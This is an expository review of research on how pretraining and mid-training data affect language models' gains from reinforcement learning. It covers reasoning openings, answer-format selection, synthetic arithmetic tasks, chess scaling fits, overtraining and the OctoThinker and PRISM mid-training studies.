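The word "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data. To test whether this association explains the word's effect, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token mid-training mixture and repeated the training from the same checkpoint.

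With "Chicken" as the opening, the model trained on the original mixture scored 2.4% on MATH-500, and the model trained on the edited mixture scored 37.2%. On one problem, the first model invented a question about chicken nuggets, while the second solved the given problem and checked its answer.

"Okay" still worked after the edit, with an accuracy of 38.3%, probably because the model had learned some of its effect before mid-training, but the model almost never chose it unprompted. The edit therefore changed how likely the model was to start reasoning this way without removing its ability to do so.

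RL can also tie a good opening to a particular prompt. After RL, Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% with its training prompt but 54.3% with another prompt. Supplying "Okay" as the start of the response raised the score with the other prompt to 92.4%. The model could solve the problems with either prompt but had learned to start well with only one.

### How the openings bear on the behavior account

These results support part of Gandhi's account. Checking phrases appeared in 97% of Olmo-3-7B's responses that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To". The model had therefore already learned a way of reasoning that includes checks during pretraining and mid-training, and RL made it use that way more often by making the "Okay" responses more common.

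But the results weaken the case for measuring what a model can do by counting behaviors in its ordinary responses. Before RL, only 28% of Olmo-3-7B's responses began with a blank line and "Okay", so an average over all responses would understate how much checking the model does when it starts that way. Researchers who want to know whether a base model lacks a behavior should also look for openings or prompts that bring it out.

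The openings also change the whole style of a response, so they can't show which part of that style improves accuracy. Checking may help, or it may just accompany the changes that do, such as clearer steps and fewer immediate guesses. The opening "To determine" worked for Qwen3-4B-Base, although it sounds like the start of an ordinary worked solution.

The two studies' results fit together best for Llama. Wang and colleagues found no opening that helped Llama-3.1-8B. With no worked examples in the prompt, 94% of its responses contained no readable answer. With worked examples, it scored 18.7%, and adding the openings lowered that to between 15.3% and 16.8%. Priming may therefore have taught Llama something that a short opening can't bring out, whereas Olmo-3-7B needed only a different start. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different tests and Llama models of different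 sizes.

### Whether the behaviors are necessary

Gandhi and colleagues call some of the behaviors necessary, but most of their experiments test whether adding them is enough. In their closest test of necessity, they primed Qwen with empty reasoning, and it then stopped exploring the behaviors and did worse in RL. But this priming discouraged all written reasoning, so the test can't show that the four behaviors in particular were necessary.

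Results on other tasks suggest that RL does not always require these reasoning behaviors to improve a model. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-7B improved without noticeably developing any of the behaviors they labeled, although most of its gain was on easy word problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved partly by writing more code.

The right amount of backtracking also depends on the task. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, RL without priming made no progress on hard Sudoku puzzles. Priming with five backtracks per example worked best for the two Qwen models. Qwen2.5-3B then reached 28.9%, compared with 14.4% after priming without backtracks, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 32.1% versus 11.8%. On Arc 1D, the easiest of the three tasks, backtracking generally lowered performance. Searching may be necessary when the first attempt usually fails, but it adds needless work when a direct solution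 works.

Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, encouraged different behaviors by varying the instructions in the training prompt. They used GRPO to train five versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, each with a different instruction: think step by step, make a plan, write code, recall relevant knowledge, or use examples (though the prompt contained none). Using a classifier adapted from Gandhi's, they found that the trained models responded in different styles.

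Even so, all five versions improved, raising the average score on five tests from 40.6% to between 44.0% and 47.6%. The version told to use examples did best, slightly ahead of the version told to think (47.0%). RL can therefore work with several styles on a base model as capable as Qwen2.5-7B, and the usual instruction to think has no clear advantage. The four behaviors may still be needed, because they may occur within more than one of these styles.

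A model that developed the behaviors during RL without having had them before would be a stronger counterexample. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports something close to this. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge which response suits a particular user's style. After SFT alone, the researchers saw only subgoal setting, but after RL they saw all four behaviors. They concluded that the starting model didn't naturally reason this way about personality traits. However, the behaviors may have been present but too rare to notice, and the starting model had already been through post-training.

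A model can also improve in RL without using a behavior more often. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compared a reasoning model before and after RL on 80 physics problems, with 100 attempts at each. The model backtracked 24.2 times per response before RL and 23.9 times after, and its average response length hardly changed. But after RL it backtracked less on failed attempts and more on problems it could solve, a change that the average count doesn't show.

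## Varying pretraining data, scale and length on purpose

Priming changes a base model that someone else has already pretrained. When Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama, the model kept the rest of what it had learned from pretraining data that Meta has not published. Researchers who pretrain their own models can change one part of pretraining, keep the rest fixed and run the same post-training on every version. Any consistent difference in the results then comes from the part they changed. This design gives the strongest evidence about causes, but pretraining is expensive, so most of these models have at most a billion parameters and are trained on a single subject.

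### Which solution format RL selects

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on open mathematical data. Almost every mixture contained the same two document collections, and the team varied which question-and-answer sets it added and how much of each. The sets cover similar mathematics, but each has a distinct solution style, so the team could trace a model's responses back to the set they resembled.

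| Question set | Size | Format of the solutions | How the team recognized the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million pairs | A Python function | The function's name, which is always the same |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million pairs | Python code between tags | The tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million pairs | Ordinary sentences | Neither of the two code markers |

For example, one question is how many crayons Martha has if she loses half of her 18 and then buys 20. A model can answer with a function that computes the result, or write that half of 18 is 9 and 9 plus 20 is 29. Responses in the last category are less certain to belong there than those in the other two, because it also includes any response that follows none of the formats.

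After pretraining, the team ran PPO on the training questions of GSM8K, rewarding only correct answers, and counted the answer formats throughout. A 150M model pretrained on all three sets began with a mixture of formats. Within one pass through the questions, it wrote almost only TinyGSM functions, and its accuracy rose most during that pass. By the end of training, majority votes over 64 answers were about 5 points more accurate, but pass@64 had fallen slightly. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model still wrote some answers in sentences. Pass@1 ended about as high, and pass@64 stayed stable.

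RL methods that compare each reward with an average or expected reward should favor the format that is right most often, even if it starts out rare. One 150M model's pretraining data included TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Before RL, 62% of the model's responses used the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% used the TinyGSM format. Answers in the TinyGSM format were more accurate, and that format became dominant within one pass of RL.

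The rule failed when Zhao and colleagues used eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1. The base model produced the two formats in proportions similar to the previous model's, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate. This time, however, RL converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and the model finished with lower accuracy. The same reversal occurred with GRPO, so it was not specific to PPO. Two base models that write a similar mix of formats before RL can therefore end up favoring different formats after it. The team did not establish the cause of the reversal.

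The favored format also changed with model size, even when the pretraining data stayed the same:

| Question sets in pretraining | Format after RL, 150M model | Format after RL, 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| All three | TinyGSM function | Sentences |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM function | Sentences |
| TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM function | OpenMathInstruct1 code |

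The team suggests that the larger model is better able to reach correct answers in words, while the smaller one depends on short, predictable code. But starting accuracy doesn't explain the change. In the 1B model pretrained on all three sets, sentences were the least common format before RL and were less accurate than TinyGSM functions. A format's room to improve during RL may matter more than its starting accuracy.

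RL also improved answers within a format. A 150M model pretrained only on TinyGSM gained accuracy even though its pretraining data contained no other format. Another series of models had one, two, four or eight copies of TinyGSM in their pretraining data. The model with eight copies gained the most from RL and reached about 60% on GSM8K.

The choice of training method affected how far a model moved toward one format. In Expert Iteration, the team sampled 64 answers per question, fine-tuned the original base model on the correct ones, and repeated the process. This produced only a mild preference for one format and was less effective than PPO. The model pretrained on eight copies of TinyGSM stayed below 45% accuracy. The team suspects that returning to the original base model in each round slowed the shift.

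The pretraining mixture had a large effect on how well the models answered harder questions. The team trained all four 1B models in the next table with the same RL on GSM8K questions, then tested them on MATH-500.

| Question sets in pretraining | MATH-500 before RL | MATH-500 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
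| All three | 33.4% | 43.8% |

The models with OpenMathInstruct2 in their pretraining data gained about 10 points, roughly twice as much as the other two, and ended more than 30 points ahead. OpenMathInstruct1 and OpenMathInstruct2 both contain synthetic problems based on MATH's training questions, but OpenMathInstruct1 is smaller and its solutions are in code. The comparison shows that pretraining data can cause a large difference after identical RL, but it doesn't separate the effects of subject, format and amount of text.

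These experiments also make it more plausible that Qwen's habit of writing code came from its pretraining data, as Shao and colleagues suspected. The experiments don't explain why random rewards strengthened that habit, because Zhao's team rewarded only correct answers.

### Problems built from counted operations

Even when the datasets are known, it is hard to tell which skills they cover. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by generating all the training text themselves. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems with worked solutions.

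Each problem starts as a graph of quantities, in which every quantity depends on others through addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The number of operations sets the difficulty. A template then turns the graph into a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. For example, a zoo has 2 elephants and three times as many lions, and the question asks for the total number of animals. Solving it takes two operations, 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 + 2 = 8. The same graph could describe 2 teachers and three times as many assistants.

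A program compares the model's written steps with the graph. An answer counts as correct only if every required step and the final number are right, so lucky guesses don't raise pass@k.

In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The base model solved nearly all of these within 128 attempts, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. The team then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

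On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128. This is weak evidence for a limit on RL, since pass@128 was already close to 100%. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations worked reliably and also improved results on problems with 15 to 20. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations hardly raised the reward, probably because so few rollouts were correct.

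Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL extends a model's ability when the training problems are hard for it but still within reach. They think this explains why studies disagree about pass@k. Pretraining covers ordinary mathematics and code well, so pass@k at large k has little room to rise on them. Studies that found large gains often used unfamiliar synthetic tasks. Their explanation is plausible, but it can't be checked for models whose pretraining data is unpublished. The new ability in this experiment was also limited, because the model already knew all four operations and learned to combine them in longer chains.

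The team then varied the share of longer problems, those with up to 10 operations, in the pretraining data, and used the same RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations each time. A larger share gave better results both before and after RL. RL added the most when the share was 20%, raising pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. It added less at higher shares, so the base model that gains most from RL is not necessarily the one that ends up best.

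### How much exposure a new context needs

To test a model in new contexts, Zhang and colleagues made zoo problems common in pretraining and school problems rare. The zoo problems had 2 to 20 operations. In the main test, the school problems had only two, so the model learned the words for schools without training on long calculations about them. Half of the RL problems were then about schools.

RL did not work well on school problems when they made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The amount needed in this setup is therefore between 0.1% and 1%.

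This range depends on what the rare examples contain and on the RL data, as two further experiments in the same study show.

| School problems in pretraining | School problems in RL | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None or 0.1%, two operations only | 50% | RL fails |
| 1%, two operations only | 50% | RL succeeds up to 20 operations |
| 1%, two operations only | 0% or 1% | Little improvement |
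| 1%, two operations only | 10% | Pass@128 rises by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, from 2 to 20 operations | 0% | Substantial improvement |

In the last row, a tenth of the exposure was enough, and RL didn't need to include any school problems, because the pretraining examples already included long calculations about schools. The one percent minimum therefore applies when a model has seen only the simplest problems in a context and then practices harder ones during RL, not to RL in general.

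Every version used 10 billion pretraining tokens, so one percent is about 100 million tokens. Because the total was fixed, the share and the number of examples changed together, and the experiment can't show which one matters.

### Dividing compute between mid-training and RL

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether mid-training or RL makes better use of a fixed amount of compute. They converted the cost of RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

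$$T_{\mathrm{RL}}\approx\frac{5}{3}\,n\,r\,\ell$$

Here n is the number of problems used in RL, r is the number of rollouts per problem, and ℓ is the combined length of a problem and its response. The factor 5/3 is the ratio of calculations per token per parameter in RL to those in next-token training. Next-token training takes about 6. RL takes 10, with 2 to generate the token, 2 to compute its probability under the reference model, and 6 for the update.

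The team estimated that 100 steps of RL, with 1,024 problems per step and six rollouts of 2,048 tokens per problem, used as much compute as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens. They assumed every rollout ran to the full length, which overstates the compute used for RL if responses were shorter.

They started from a base model that had seen 2 to 10 operations. Both later stages used mostly problems with 11 to 14. The team compared mid-training alone, RL alone and three mixtures, with these results:

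- On 11 to 14 operations, giving RL 20% of the compute produced the best pass@1.
- On 15 to 20 operations, giving RL 80% produced the best pass@1.
- For pass@128 on 15 to 20 operations, the 80% mixture was best at a budget of 4.2 billion tokens, but RL alone was best from 8.4 billion upward.

In the paper's main figure, combining mid-training with RL beats RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. The third result shows that this advantage doesn't hold for every budget and measure. A little mid-training seems most useful when compute is limited, because RL then has less time to find the first correct solutions.

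### Pretraining loss and the score after RL

Zhang's experiments varied what the model learned but kept its size and the amount of text fixed. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied model size and the amount of data, using chess instead of language. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on moves from human games, then used SFT to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. They then ran GRPO on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if the model found every correct move.

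The main analysis used 36 RL runs, starting from different checkpoints of models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. The team related the results to pretraining loss, measured on games the model hadn't seen. This loss is the average penalty for assigning low probability to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better prediction.

At a fixed amount of RL compute, models with lower pretraining loss almost always solved more puzzles. The absolute rank correlation between pretraining loss and score was 0.93 at the smallest RL compute considered and 0.99 near the largest. Pretraining loss predicted the score better after a lot of RL than before any.

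The team summarized the runs in a formula:

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C-20\big)$$

$$f(L)=0.031+129.9\,e^{-12.85L}$$

$$g(N,T)=a+b\log_{10}T+c\log_{10}N$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- R is pass@1, as a fraction, on puzzles of intermediate difficulty.
- L is pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens.
- C is RL compute in FLOPs, the number of basic calculations. The 20 stands for a reference level of 10²⁰ FLOPs.
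- f is the score at that reference level, and g is how much the score rises each time RL compute grows tenfold.
- a, b and c are constants fitted to the runs.

At the reference level, lowering the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the predicted score from about 14% to 24%. The amount of pretraining text also affects how fast the score improves, but less. When the team refitted the formula without one of the four model sizes, b was between 0.016 and 0.019. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens therefore raises the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute by less than 2 points.

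Because the formula has no upper limit, it applies only to the part of training before scores level off. Shen and colleagues could estimate a ceiling only for the 20M models, because only those runs came close enough to leveling off. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% on a broader set of puzzles, and checkpoints with lower pretraining loss had higher estimated ceilings. This is more direct evidence than a short run can give that pretraining sets a ceiling, though it covers only ten runs of one small model.

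### How accurate the predictions are

To test the formula, Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time, refitted it on the other 35 and predicted the missing run. The typical error was 1.9 points when they estimated the pretraining loss from the model's size and number of tokens, and 1.0 point when they used the measured loss. The 1.9-point figure may be slightly too low, because they did not refit the loss estimate each time they left out a run.

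Leaving out all runs of the largest model (680M) is a harder test, because the formula must extrapolate beyond the sizes used to fit it. The error for that model was 4.8 points.

The formula predicts differences between checkpoints better than changes during a single run. Some runs were almost flat, so an error of 2 points was large compared with the change in score. When the formula used estimated losses, its predictions for the typical run were less accurate than the run's average score would have been. Developers could use such a formula to choose a checkpoint, but it would be less reliable for deciding whether to continue RL from there.

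### How to split compute between pretraining and RL

Shen and colleagues used the fitted formula to estimate the best way to split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. A longer pretraining run gives RL a better start but leaves less compute for it. For small budgets, most of the compute should go to pretraining. As the budget grows, additional pretraining lowers the loss less, and RL should get a larger share. The estimated RL share rose from about 20% at budgets where a 50M model was the best choice to about 28% at budgets where a 680M model was best. The predicted score changed little near the best split, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

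The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also depends on the measure. Pass@1 kept rising with RL, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell. Extra compute often raised pass@16 more when spent on pretraining than on RL.

To find out why, the team compared the probabilities of individual moves before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely under the base model. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that were already likely.

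The team also tested this relation outside chess, in a limited way. They pretrained a 1B model with the OLMo-2 design on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then ran SFT and RL on 14 checkpoints. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and scores rose faster with RL in checkpoints pretrained on more text.

In both chess and mathematics, the team lowered the loss by using larger models or more text, without changing the kind of data, so their results don't imply that you can rank base models trained on different kinds of data by their loss. In Zhao's experiments, the choice of question sets changed both the format RL selected and the gain on MATH-500, and a single average loss might not have predicted either effect.

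### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

A lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee a better model after every kind of post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but after instruction tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3 points lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2 points lower on ARC's science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens.

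The team calls this catastrophic overtraining. They chose the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each checkpoint and averaged the results of three runs, so a single bad setting or run is unlikely to explain the drop. But all the checkpoints came from one pretraining run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint differed from the final one in pretraining learning rate as well as in the amount of training text.

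To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then added random noise to the finished models' parameters and measured how much worse the models became at predicting web text.

The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. At first, the base model improved faster than the damage grew, so the model with added noise still got better with more pretraining. Past a certain point, the damage grew faster than the base model improved, and the model with added noise got worse. This point came earlier when more noise was added.

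The team used a simplified model, a linear network with two layers, to show how this can happen. Such a network learns a task's features one after another, from the strongest to the weakest. After noise of size γ, learning the n-th feature changes the expected loss by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n=2d\gamma^2\sigma_n-\sigma_n^2$$

where σ_n is the strength of the feature and d the width of the network. The second term is what the network gains by learning the feature. The first is what it loses because noise can now disturb that feature. Suppose 2dγ² is 1. Learning a feature of strength 3 gains 9 and costs 3, so the loss falls by 6. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 gains 0.25 and costs 0.5, so the loss rises. Late in pretraining, only weak features are left, and each makes the network better before the noise but worse after it.

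Fine-tuning makes larger and more orderly changes than noise, but the small language models followed the same pattern. At a fixed learning rate, the longer a model had been pretrained, the more fine-tuning damaged what it had already learned. A lower learning rate reduced the damage but could prevent the model from learning the new task well. Even with the best learning rate for each task, fine-tuning did more damage to web-text prediction as pretraining lengthened in four of the tasks tested, including mathematics and code. In two tasks, longer pretraining eventually worsened performance on the new task itself.

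### Where overtraining has and hasn't appeared

Springer and colleagues found no overall harm from pretraining OLMo-7B for longer, up to 3 trillion tokens. It may differ from OLMo-1B because it was trained on less text per parameter. OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter and OLMo-7B on about 430, while a well-known estimate puts the most efficient ratio for pretraining at roughly 20. Llama-3-8B, with 15 trillion tokens, was trained on almost 1,900 per parameter. Larger models might therefore show the harm too if they are trained on enough text, but the tests on OLMo-7B don't settle this.

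The harm from longer pretraining also depends on the task measured. When the team trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its score on that task but lowered its score on PIQA, a text-only test of everyday physical reasoning. Longer pretraining can therefore make a model better at the new task while causing it to lose more of its earlier ability.

In the chess experiments, better-pretrained checkpoints of a given size consistently did better after SFT. This limits how general the harm from longer pretraining can be, but it isn't a failed replication, because Shen and colleagues tested their models on the puzzles they had trained them for, and their 1B mathematics model saw only about 200 tokens per parameter.

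Springer's team left RL to future work. Mao and colleagues found that RL with correct rewards improved OLMo-2 7B much more when applied to a checkpoint from the end of pretraining than to an early one, so the later checkpoint was not harder to improve in that case. They tested accuracy on arithmetic but did not test whether the model forgot other abilities.

### What carries over to larger models

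Experiments on small models can prove that a change in pretraining can cause an effect, but the effect may not persist in larger models. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, RL concentrated on one format at both 150M and 1B parameters, but the favored format changed. The tendency to concentrate on one format is thus a better guide to larger models than which format was favored. Springer's results leave more doubt about larger models, because the harm seen in OLMo-1B was absent from OLMo-7B at the same number of tokens.

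Exact numbers transfer least well from chess to language models. Chess models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens and need no knowledge of the world. In the team's fit, the data-dependent part of the loss shrinks with an exponent of 0.68, compared with about 0.28 in an earlier fit for language. The best share of compute for RL could therefore be quite different for a language model.

The 1% threshold for school problems has a similar limitation. In a pretraining set of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 10 billion, as much text as Zhang and colleagues' entire pretraining set, so a share too small for their model could give a large one plenty of practice. Ordinary text also doesn't separate contexts sharply, so a model that has read little about schools may have learned similar calculations from text about hospitals or shops.

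Predicting the results of new models before training them would test the formula better than fitting it to existing models. Shen and colleagues took a small step in this direction by testing it on four more runs of chess models with 32 and 410 million parameters, sizes they had not used to fit the formula. The typical error was 2.3 points, but both sizes were between those of the smallest and largest models in the fit.

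## Mid-training designed to prepare a model for RL

Most developers can't afford to repeat such pretraining experiments on a large model, but they can add a mid-training stage to a finished one. Several teams have designed such stages to prepare models for RL, and their models score higher after RL. Most of these models also score higher before RL, though, so a better final score doesn't prove that RL itself worked better.

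### Telling a higher start from a larger RL gain

To separate the two, a reader needs four scores: the original base model's before and after RL (B₀ and B₁) and the mid-trained model's before and after the same RL (M₀ and M₁). The extra RL gain E is then

$$E=(M_1-M_0)-(B_1-B_0)=(M_1-B_1)-(M_0-B_0)$$

Suppose RL raises the base model's score from 10% to 20%. If it raises the mid-trained model's score from 40% to 50%, E is zero, and mid-training has only raised the starting score. If the mid-trained model reaches 60%, E is 10 points. The second form of the equation needs only the gaps between the two models before and after RL, which papers report more often.

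E can mislead in two ways. A high starting score limits how much a model can gain, since a model that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points. Some of a model's RL gain may also come only from learning the answer format.

### OctoThinker and the gap between Llama and Qwen

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined whether mid-training could make Llama respond to RL as Qwen does. They first ran the same GRPO recipe on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, using 16 rollouts per question. Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer, and its scores rose on both easy and hard tests. Llama usually opened with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. It gained little on most tests and got worse on GSM8K.

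The team then mid-trained Llama on various mixtures, mostly for 20 billion tokens, and ran RL on each version. The table compares pairs of versions.

| Change in mid-training | Effect before RL | Effect after RL |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMath-Web-Pro instead of FineMath-4plus, both web mathematics | Slightly better | Much better |
| 10% short worked solutions added to the web text | Marginal gain | No gain |
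| 10% long reasoning traces added to the web text | Marginal gain | Large gain, but unstable training |
| 100 billion tokens instead of 70 billion | About equal | Better |

In three of the four comparisons, a small gap between checkpoints before RL became a larger one after it, so mid-training did more than raise the starting score. The last row is the clearest case because the two checkpoints began RL at about the same level. The team tested models with worked examples in the prompt before RL and without them afterward, so subtracting a model's score before RL from its score after RL would be misleading. Comparing the gaps between checkpoints avoids this problem.

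The first row shows that some mathematical text prepares a model for RL much better than other mathematical text, but "quality" here covers several things. The team built MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, its larger version of the web data, by selecting pages with a classifier and having Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rewrite them. As in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment with filtered web mathematics, some of the benefit may come from the larger model that rewrote the text. The FineMath version's responses also reached the length limit during RL, so part of the gap reflects a training run that went wrong.

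The short and long solutions differed in source as well as length. The short ones came from MegaMath-QA, which draws on miscellaneous web pages, and the long ones from OpenR1-Math-220K, which is closer to competition problems. In later trials, the team found that the source of question-answer data strongly affected RL results, and they chose sets built from GSM8K, MATH and similar collections. Raising the share of such data helped until it reached about 30% of the mixture. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from practice on the kinds of question used in RL and the tests.

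Long reasoning traces brought the largest gains of any question-answer data but also made RL unstable. Response length would jump and accuracy would suddenly fall. Adding 1% of instruction-following data made the short solutions useful but didn't prevent the collapse with long traces. A prompt that described a conversation between a user and an assistant made response length grow more smoothly. Also raising the response limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192, made training stable through 400 steps.

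The final recipe has two stages. In the first, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, which let the team start the second stage from any checkpoint. The data was 72.5% MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, and the rest was general web text, code and a little question-answer data. In the second stage, each model split into three branches that trained on 20 billion more tokens while the learning rate fell to a tenth of its initial value, which made the new data shape the model's behavior more efficiently. All three branches used 30% question-answer data, with long reasoning traces in one, short solutions in another and both in the hybrid.

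| 3B model | Average on four mathematics tests before RL |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6 |
| After the first stage | 21.7 |
| Long branch | 23.5 |
| Short branch | 25.5 |
| Hybrid branch | 27.3 |

The long branch scored lowest of the three before RL but highest after it, about level with Qwen2.5-3B after the same RL. The other two finished slightly behind. A developer who chose a branch by its score before RL would therefore have chosen the wrong one. At 1B, the long branch started lowest and stayed slightly behind, so long traces may need a larger model.

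Wang and colleagues applied RL only to the 1B and 3B models, and they found the match with Qwen at 3B. The result shows that training on 220 billion well-chosen tokens can close the gap on mathematics, but it doesn't show how Qwen got its advantage. The long branch also learned from traces written by stronger reasoning models.

### PRISM across four model families

Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried a similar approach on seven base models from IBM's Granite, Llama, Mistral and Nvidia's Nemotron-H families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Each trained on about 27 billion tokens of general web text, mathematics, code, science and chat. They ran the full comparison of mid-training and RL mixtures on three of the models. The table gives their average score on mathematics, code and science tests, with each subject counting equally.

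| Base model | Base | After mid-training | After RL | Added by mid-training | Added by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 | 21.1 | 29.7 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 11.2 | 29.5 | 41.8 | 18.3 | 12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.2 | 25.1 | 35.1 | 15.9 | 10.1 |

Mid-training added 14 to 18 points and RL another 9 to 12. The scores after RL come from the best checkpoint of each run, which slightly favors RL. More importantly, the table doesn't include a score for RL on the original base model, so it can't show whether mid-training raised the gain from RL.

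The team ran RL directly on four base models, and for Granite they state how far the result fell short of RL after mid-training. That is enough to use the second form of the equation:

| Subject, Granite-3.3-8B | Gap before RL | Gap after RL | Extra RL gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 39.8 | about 37 | about −3 |
| Code | 8.5 | about 14 | about +5 |
| Science | 6.6 | about 5 | about −2 |

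For Granite, mid-training increased the gain from RL in code, but in mathematics and science it mainly raised the score from which RL started. For Llama and Mistral, however, RL on the original base models lowered the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, while RL after mid-training raised it by 15 points or more.

The mathematics average also combines MATH-500 and AIME, where the results were very different. RL on the original Granite model improved its MATH-500 score noticeably but left its 2024 and 2025 AIME scores near zero. Mid-training raised Granite's 2024 AIME score from 0.5% to 37.2%, and RL then brought it to about 40%. Llama and Mistral followed the same pattern, with RL adding about 3 to 4 points on each AIME after mid-training and almost nothing without it. The extra RL gain on contest problems was small compared with the gain from mid-training itself.

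The choice of RL questions put the original base models at a disadvantage. Runwal and colleagues chose the questions using the mid-trained Granite model, keeping only mathematics questions that it answered correctly in exactly one of 16 attempts. A much weaker base model would rarely answer such questions correctly, and Mistral-7B had already collapsed on hard questions in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. The AIME results therefore show that these base models couldn't learn from these questions, but easier questions might have improved them more.

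The mid-trained models also received more training in total. Training on 27 billion tokens takes as much compute as about 1,300 of Zhang and colleagues' RL steps, by the conversion they used in their synthetic mid-training comparison.

Nemotron-H was the exception. RL on its original base model made moderate progress on both AIME exams, although it ended well below the mid-trained version. The base model already solved 49.5% of MATH-500, compared with 1.7% to 26.1% for the other three. The team suggests that Nemotron-H's pretraining data contained stronger mathematics. This result fits the view that RL needs a reasonable success rate to start from and that mid-training is one way to provide it. Granite-4 Micro would be another good test, since its base model scored 50.4% on MATH-500 and 16.1% on the 2024 AIME, but the team didn't run RL on it without mid-training.

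Some of the 14 to 18 points probably come from clearer answers. The original Nemotron-H scored 4.2% on GPQA-Diamond, where random guessing would score 25%, so most of its answers must have been missing or unreadable. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.5% on MATH-500 in *PRISM* but 20.8% in *OctoThinker*, where the prompt included four worked examples.

Runwal and colleagues also compared the models' parameters. Mid-training changed more than 90% of them by at least 1%, while RL changed only about 4% to 6% by that much. RL changed nearly the same share, and largely the same parts of the network, whether or not the model had been mid-trained. RL's failure on the original base models therefore wasn't due to changing too little, since similarly small changes improved the mid-trained models more.

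Mid-training also made Granite worse at finding information in long inputs. The training texts were at most 8,192 tokens long, and Granite's score on a test of this skill with 128,000-token inputs fell from 59.1 to 6.5. Averaging in some of the original model's parameters and training briefly on long texts brought the score back up to 42.2.

### Science data before RL or during it

The *PRISM* experiments also varied whether the mid-training data and the RL questions included science. One mid-training mixture contained mathematics and code, and the other added science. The table gives scores on GPQA-Diamond.

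| Base model | Science in mid-training | Before RL | RL without science | RL with science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 19.5 | 23.1 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 21.0 | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | No | 19.0 | 35.5 | 35.7 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | Yes | 29.1 | 52.9 | 51.5 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 16.0 | 29.1 | 28.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 24.1 | 40.9 | 41.8 |

Within each row, including science questions in RL changed the score by at most 2 points in either direction. Between a model's two rows, including science in mid-training made a difference of 11 to 17 points after RL. The paper's summary gives this mid-training effect as 17 to 28 points, but its results table doesn't support that range.

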